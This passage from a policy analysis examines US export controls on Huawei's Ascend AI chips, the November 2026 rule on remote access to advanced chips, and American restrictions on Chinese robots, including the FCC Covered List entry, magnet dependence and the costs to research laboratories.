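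The United States has also tried to stop other countries from buying Huawei's accelerators. The Entity List could not do that, so American officials turned to another export rule, which prohibits anyone from knowingly dealing in goods made or moved in violation of American export controls. In May 2025 BIS warned that Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips probably fell under this rule, because Huawei needed a licence for chips made with American software or equipment and presumably had none. Anyone who buys, uses or services such a chip could then face penalties, even in a country with no restriction of its own.

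BIS at first described using Ascend chips anywhere in the world as a violation. Within days it softened the wording to a warning about the risk of using them. China's commerce ministry called the guidance abusive and threatened legal action against anyone who helped enforce it.

That month a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system running on Ascend chips, and her office withdrew the remarks a day later. This suggests that the warning could influence a foreign government, although Malaysia gave no public explanation. A cloud company that needs Nvidia chips has a lot to lose by offending Washington, as large camera installers with federal contracts did, while a company that can't get Nvidia chips anyway has much less to fear.

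From December 2027, US federal agencies may not buy electronics that contain chips from SMIC, which rules out current Ascend products. The ban covers almost no demand, because the agencies were never going to buy these products.

Ascend chips have hardly spread outside China, but the restrictions may not be the reason. In 2025 Kessler expected China to take nearly all of Huawei's output, and a maker that can't satisfy its home market has few chips to export with or without an American warning. As with the rule on connected cars, acting before the product arrived cost little but makes the effect nearly impossible to measure. The restrictions will be tested if Chinese output ever exceeds Chinese companies' demand.

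Another American policy could make it harder to keep Ascend out. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Commerce Department feared that chips sent there would end up with Chinese companies. Customers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction, so an American cloud company can still build in Malaysia without a licence, but sending chips to a Malaysian one now requires one. If licences are slow, a local company that wants its own hardware has more reason to consider Huawei.

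### Could other countries refuse American chips?

European, Asian and Latin American governments also worry about depending on a single foreign country for AI hardware, but a purchasing ban would do little to reduce that dependence. In the quarter to July 2026, customers headquartered outside the United States, Taiwan and China provided $1.3 billion of Nvidia's $96.2 billion in revenue, or 1.3%. This understates foreign demand, because many foreign buyers get their chips inside servers that Taiwanese companies assemble, or rent them from American cloud companies. Indirect buying is a further difficulty for a ban, because a ministry that rents computing power from Amazon or Microsoft doesn't choose the chip, just as the buyer of an electric car rarely chooses the battery cell.

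The main alternatives to Nvidia are also American. Nvidia's chips account for more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's for much of the rest, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*. If a government barred only Nvidia, its agencies would probably buy from another American designer, just as Section 889 led some camera buyers to choose Chinese brands that the law didn't name. TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, whichever company designs them, so switching designers wouldn't reduce the danger from a war or blockade there.

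Rules on suppliers reach much further than purchasing bans. Nvidia, Google and Amazon must obey American export law, and the November 2026 rule makes it harder for factories to assume that a chip designed by an unapproved company falls outside the controls. Most countries depend on TSMC's factories for AI chips as heavily as Huawei once did for its phones, although Washington has so far not wanted to cut most of them off.

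### Few buyers, hidden users

A few large companies buy most accelerators, so the buyers look more like telephone companies than camera owners. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Three direct customers provided 54% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to April 2026. Britain had to monitor 35 operators, and China's task is easier still because about ten companies do most of the buying there. China's import licences also cover private purchases, so its measures resemble Britain's 5G order or the FCC's drone listing more than they resemble Section 889. If Beijing had restricted only state-funded data centres, the internet companies could have kept buying Nvidia chips with their own money.

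China lacks the substitutes that a ban needs to displace a dominant supplier. British operators could buy from Nokia and Ericsson, but Huawei can't make enough chips for Chinese companies. Chinese buyers are closer to the farmers who had no replacement for DJI's spraying drones, although China's government has a strong reason to keep its companies supplied and has let some foreign chips in.

Accelerators are easier to trace than relabelled cameras in some ways. They come from few factories, and thousands of them in one building use as much power as a town. But a front company can get past checks at the factory, as happened when TSMC unknowingly made processors for Huawei. The user can also be harder to find than the chip, because a Chinese company can rent time on Nvidia chips in a foreign data centre without owning or importing any. None of the earlier markets had an equivalent, since hardware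 such as a camera has to be in the place where it is used.

The November 2026 rule is meant to close this gap. It requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres anywhere that provide "significant" computing power to companies that are based in China or have their ultimate parent there, as Morrison Foerster explains. BIS (2026) said the purpose was to stop companies from getting around the export controls by remote access. Data centre owners must find out who ultimately owns their customers, the same burden that the suspended 50% rule would put on exporters. The rule is less than three weeks old, so it has no results yet. It could reduce Chinese companies' spending with Nvidia on products other than licensed Hopper chips. That spending was about $4.5 billion in the quarter to April 2026 and $7 billion in the next, and the rule's effect depends on how much of it goes into data centres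 abroad.

It would also help China's policy. Beijing has told companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland, which lets them use American chips without displacing Huawei's at home. If Washington closes that route, Chinese companies will need more domestic chips, and Chinese chipmakers will have more orders than they can fill. How much output rises will depend on how soon SMIC and Chinese memory makers can do without the machines that Washington and its allies won't let them buy.

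## What do the cases imply for robots?

Washington has restricted mobile robots while few are in use, as it did with connected cars. This time, though, no prohibitive tariff was keeping Chinese robots out, and Chinese companies already lead the world market.

### Who makes robots and who buys them

About 15,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in 2025, according to the research firm Omdia, cited in *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (Chan, 2026). The Chinese companies Unitree and AgiBot each shipped more than 5,000, while the American companies Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred or fewer.

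Sales have since grown quickly. Counterpoint Research, another research firm, counted more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026. *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) reports that the five largest makers in the third quarter were all Chinese and together had 85% of shipments. AgiBot, Unitree and UBTech alone had about 75%.

The totals are rough, because many of them rest on what the makers report. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) collected three estimates for the first half of 2026, and TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) gives a fourth:

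| Who counted | What they counted | Humanoids, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | Worldwide shipments | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | Worldwide shipments | More than 22,000 |
| IDC | Chinese shipments, 77.9% of the world total | More than 19,000 |
| A Chinese industry alliance | Chinese makers' shipments | More than 30,000 |

China is far ahead by all of these counts. IDC's figures imply a world total of about 24,000, close to Counterpoint's, while the Chinese alliance's count for China alone is larger than any worldwide estimate.

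Unitree also leads in four-legged robots, with about 70% of world sales in 2024, according to GGII, a Chinese research firm. The best-known American model is Spot, made by Boston Dynamics, which belongs to the South Korean carmaker Hyundai.

The market for industrial robot arms is much older and larger, and less lopsided. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 industrial robots installed in 2024, 54% of them in China and only about 34,000 in the United States. Chinese makers sold 57% of the robots installed in their own country that year, but Japanese and European firms such as Fanuc, Yaskawa and ABB remain strong elsewhere.

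Nvidia has said that Unitree's biggest customers are American academic and research institutions, according to The Standard's *Trump administration bans new Chinese humanoid robots to protect US AI buildout*. Universities do much of their research with federal grants, so a rule on federal money could reach far more of the American market for humanoids and robot dogs than it did of the markets for cameras or drones.

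That may not last. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) attributes most of the recent worldwide growth to shops, theme parks and other public venues.

### The restrictions so far

In May 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) asked the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and the FCC to examine Unitree, citing its ties to the Chinese military. All three agencies have since taken some action on robots, though only the Pentagon's names Unitree:

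| Measure | What it does or would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese military companies list | Bars Defense Department contracts with Unitree, and from June 2027 purchases that include its products | In force |
| FCC Covered List entry | Blocks new models of foreign-made mobile robots for private buyers | In force since 28 July |
| Commerce Department investigation | Could lead to tariffs on robots and industrial machinery | Trade talks until April 2027 |
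| FCC limit on research imports | Would cut an allowance from 4,000 units to 40 | Proposed |
| American Security Robotics Act | Would stop federal agencies buying or operating Chinese humanoids | Introduced |
| GUARD Act, security review | Would put Chinese humanoids and robot dogs on the Covered List unless agencies cleared them | House hearing in July |
| GUARD Act, in the House defence bill | Would stop the Pentagon buying humanoids from adversary countries | Passed the House only |

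Two different bills share the name GUARD Act. The first gives agencies a year to review the robots, and any they have not reviewed by then face restrictions automatically, according to IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security fears* (2026). Congress used the same mechanism against DJI. The second is part of the annual defence bill that the House passed on 22 July, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026). By mid-October the Senate's version had cleared the Armed Services Committee but not the full Senate, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). The defence bill does not appear to have become law since.

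The FCC's entry is the broadest measure in force. It covers any robot that moves over the ground, weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) with its dock, and has a sensor, a data connection of at least 200 kilobits per second and software to control it. That includes humanoids, robot dogs and warehouse vehicles, but not factory arms fixed in one place. It also includes most robot vacuums and lawn mowers, as the FCC confirmed in guidance cited in K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026).

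Whether the entry covers a robot depends on where the maker builds it, regardless of ownership or design. As with drones, a new model stays off the list if it meets the Buy American standard, which requires at least 65% American components, rising to 75% in 2029. The entry therefore covers a South Korean robot, while a Chinese company could avoid it by opening a factory in Ohio and buying American parts. DJI doesn't have this option because the drone entry names it.

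Foreign makers can also apply to the Pentagon for conditional approval. They have until 1 January 2028 and must say how many people they will hire in America, how much factory space they will add and how much they will invest, according to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). Reuters' sources, quoted in the Standard article, expected the government to exempt many suppliers from outside China.

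As with drones, retailers may go on selling models that the FCC approved before the listing. Drones offer the best evidence of how soon such a rule affects sales. Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban* reports that Chinese civilian drone exports to the United States fell by 60–70% from a year earlier after DJI's listing. This is the strongest sign so far that the drone listing cut sales and not just launches, although DJI already had trouble with American customs and importers may have stocked up beforehand. Robot sales could fall sooner if makers replace their models faster. A company that replaces half its range every year would have no current models to sell in America after two years, compared with four for the camera maker in the earlier example, which replaced a quarter each year.

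The first exception came within three months, when the FCC gave Intel a one-year waiver on 22 October to avoid disrupting its chip factories, according to Reuters' *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices* (2026). This is evidently the waiver that the *Covered List Roundup* describes as the first to allow hardware changes to an already approved robot. If one of America's largest manufacturers needed relief that soon, smaller firms probably depend on foreign robots too.

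The Commerce Department's investigation, which covers the factory arms that the FCC left out, concluded that imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. President Trump responded on 28 October with the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (2026), a proclamation that orders talks with trading partners. Tariffs could follow after 180 days, according to Stan's *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says* (2026). The investigation was the third of its kind in about three months to end in talks instead of tariffs, after those into wind turbines and commercial aircraft, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國評估進口機器人威脅國安 川普暫不課關稅尋求協商* (2026). A tariff would raise the price for every importer, as tariffs on Chinese car batteries did, but it would also fall on Japanese and European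 arms that American factories can't easily replace.

### Inside a robot's joints

A humanoid usually has more than twenty powered joints. Each has an actuator, a unit that combines an electric motor, a reducer (a gearbox that turns fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement) and sensors that measure position or force.

Motors depend on China more than any other robot part. Small, powerful motors use magnets made from the rare-earth metal neodymium, often with a little dysprosium or terbium to keep them strong when hot. The IEA estimates that China made about 94% of the world's permanent magnets of this kind in 2024.

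On 4 April 2025, during a tariff dispute with Washington, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets that contain them. Foreign buyers had to explain who would use the magnets and for what. Licences came slowly, and in May China's magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year before. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week because it lacked magnets. Elon Musk said the controls had affected Tesla's Optimus humanoid, because Beijing wanted an assurance that the magnets would not be put to military use.

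Exports recovered over the summer after the two governments reached a truce, but the April licensing rule is still in force, because China has suspended only the wider controls of October 2025. A foreign government can therefore decide whether a robot maker in Texas or Bavaria gets a part with no good substitute, as happened to Huawei with TSMC. The robot maker has more room to adapt, because it can redesign a motor to use less dysprosium, or accept weaker magnets and more weight, whereas Huawei could not build a leading phone with an old chip.

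Reducers are the main robot part that China does not dominate. Two Japanese companies, Nabtesco and Harmonic Drive Systems, have long led the market, though Chinese rivals are growing. American firms would struggle to catch up because they lack both the gears and the machines to make them. *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?* (Sun, 2026) found no confirmed American volume producer of the grinders that finish small, precise gears. The United States imported about half of the machine tools it used in 2025, $5.8 billion out of $11.4 billion.

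Robot makers face the same battery problem Skydio had, since China makes nearly all small battery cells. The supply of sensors is more mixed. Sony of Japan leads in camera chips, but Chinese companies such as Hesai and RoboSense make most lidar units for cars and sell cheap versions for robots.

Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the parts for one of Tesla's humanoids would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them. The ratio of nearly three to one is probably more useful than either figure, since component prices are falling fast. An American robot that avoided Chinese parts would have a cost disadvantage largely unrelated to how well its maker ran the factory.

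### How far federal money reaches

Nobody publishes data on American robot purchases by type of buyer, so the figures here are assumptions. Suppose American buyers take 100 humanoids and robot dogs a year. Universities and laboratories buy 50, using federal grants for half of them. Federal agencies buy 10, and private companies and individuals buy 40. Chinese makers supply 80% of what universities and laboratories buy, 20% of what agencies buy and 60% of what companies and individuals buy, for a total of 66.

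If agencies stopped buying Chinese robots, the Chinese share would fall from 66% to 64%. Suppose Congress also barred laboratories from spending grants on them, as it did with drones, and 80% of the affected purchases switched to other suppliers. Chinese makers would lose another 16 sales (25 × 80% × 80%), leaving them with 48%. Restricting both agency purchases and grant spending could therefore cut their American sales by more than a quarter, much more than any procurement ban could have achieved with drones.

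Now suppose that private purchases grow from 40 to 240 while the others stay the same:

| Restriction | Chinese share today | Chinese share after private demand grows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 62% |
| Federal agencies stop buying | 64% | 61% |
| Agencies stop, and most grant-funded buyers switch | 48% | 56% |

The same two rules now reduce the share by only six points. In this example, grants matter mainly because the market is young, so a grant rule passed five years from now might do little.

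The table also assumes that rivals can fill the orders. American companies made so few humanoids in 2025 that even a modest number of laboratories changing supplier might have to wait or do without. Current law has no grant rule for robots, so any pressure to change supplier has to come from the FCC entry, which affects laboratories only as older models disappear.

### Acting early, and its price for researchers

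Supporters of early restrictions mostly cite drones as a precedent. Michael Robbins, who heads the trade association for uncrewed vehicles, told a House hearing in July that China's "playbook" for drones "is now aimed at robotics", according to IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security* (2026). His association's members include companies that compete with the Chinese makers, but the comparison has some merit because DJI was already dominant when the first restrictions came.

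The learning curve partly supports him. AgiBot had built 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Suppose an American company has built 500. At the 20% learning rate used earlier, its unit cost would be about 3.3 times AgiBot's. If it then built 5,000 robots to fill protected orders while AgiBot built another 20,000, its unit cost would fall to about 1.9 times AgiBot's. The drone maker in the earlier example closed less of its gap with 250,000 protected sales because its rival had already built millions.

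But a ban only removes a competitor without creating those orders. Customers may respond by buying nothing, particularly while a humanoid is still closer to an experiment than a tool. Five thousand robots is also many times what Tesla or Figure shipped in 2025. China's battery policy worked by paying private customers to buy from protected firms, and none of the American robot measures does that yet.

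Unitree would probably survive the loss of its American sales. It made a profit of 387 million yuan on revenue of 1.8 billion yuan (about $270 million) in the first nine months of 2026. Chan quotes Kangyuxiao Li, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, who expects the FCC's rule to protect American developers from price competition without slowing Chinese developers much. That is a poor result if the aim is to weaken the Chinese companies, but it matters less if the aim is to keep their robots out of American power stations.

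Early action would hurt researchers first. A laboratory with $180,000 could buy six Chinese humanoids at $30,000 each, but only two if the permitted model cost three times as much. It could not then run an experiment that needs four robots working together, and breaking one would halve its fleet. Teams in Zurich or Shenzhen would not face this limit. The FCC's proposal to cut the research import allowance from 4,000 units to 40 would make the problem worse by closing a route for robots that lack an authorization.

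A supplier's hold on a market begins in laboratories. Students learn one company's software, publish code that runs on its machines and keep using both when they move into industry. The humanoid reference design that Nvidia released in June 2026 uses a Unitree body, so developers who follow it will build around a Chinese machine. Unitree's hold is weaker than that of CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips, because much robotics software can run on several makers' robots. However, a program trained to balance one body usually needs retraining for another.

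On the present evidence, the case for acting early is good for robots that will work near critical equipment. It is much weaker for robots in university laboratories, where the security risk is usually small and cheap machines matter most. A government that wanted to cover the laboratories anyway could pay the difference in price, though no proposal so far includes money for this. If laboratories bought 1,000 robots a year at an extra $60,000 each, the subsidy would be $60 million a year, a little over 1% of the budget for replacing rural carriers' Huawei and ZTE equipment.

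A sudden ban can create its own problem. An industry specialist quoted by Robotics Center (2026) said that, with drones, the government cut off the Chinese supply before it had planned how to increase production at home. J. J. Ghosh (2026), in *The Dominance of Chinese Humanoid Robotics and a Rare Bi-Partisan Congressional Bill*, suspects that the bill to stop federal purchases is partly about protecting American companies that have fallen behind. That may be so, but officials openly say that building a domestic industry is one aim of the newer restrictions, so it is fair to judge the restrictions by that aim.

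### What a rule would have to cover

The security argument for restricting robots relies heavily on software flaws. According to K&L Gates, the government cited a flaw found in early 2026 that exposed camera feeds, microphone audio and maps from thousands of household robots, and a 2025 exploit that let an attacker take over a Unitree robot and search for others nearby. Neither incident required Beijing's involvement, and badly written software is a risk whatever country it comes from. An attacker who controls a 35-kilogram machine with arms can also act physically, which one who controls a camera can't.

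Software updates can fix security flaws in robots or introduce new ones, as they can with DJI's drones. The FCC has let makers send certain updates to already approved robots until at least 1 January 2029. A stricter rule could require an independent company in the United States to inspect and sign each update before any robot accepted it. This would be slower and cost money, but it would also protect people who already own the robots, which a ban on sales can't do.

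Data links need separate treatment. Nvidia says that data from its robots built on Unitree bodies will stay in the United States, and a rule could make such a promise enforceable by requiring a robot to work without contacting its maker's servers. The FCC's test counts only the cost of the hardware, so a robot built in America from American parts can run Chinese control software and stay off the list. The connected-vehicle rule is better on this point because it also covers software.

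The 65% test for parts doesn't remove the deepest dependence, which is on Chinese magnets. Suppose a robot's parts cost $40,000, including $20,000 for actuators. If the actuators come from China or Japan, the American share can't exceed 50% and the robot fails. If a factory in Ohio assembles them around Chinese magnets, they count as American, because the Buy American test depends on where each component was made, not on where its materials came from. The robot can then pass, but Beijing can still stop production by refusing a magnet licence.

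Since October 2026, a separate FCC rule has barred new devices containing processors and other logic parts from companies named on the Covered List. The rule would not cover Unitree's parts in another firm's robot, because the list names a class of robots and not Unitree. The Pentagon's 2027 rule may cover such parts, but only in military purchases.

Relabelling should be harder than it was with cameras, because a new Unitree model sold under a Texan company's name is still foreign-made. Companies will be tempted to falsify the paperwork instead. One could import a nearly finished robot, add a shell and a computer in America, and overstate what those parts cost. Applicants certify that their own products are not covered, much as resellers once certified cameras that turned out to be Dahua's. Inspectors would need to see invoices for the parts and occasionally open a robot.
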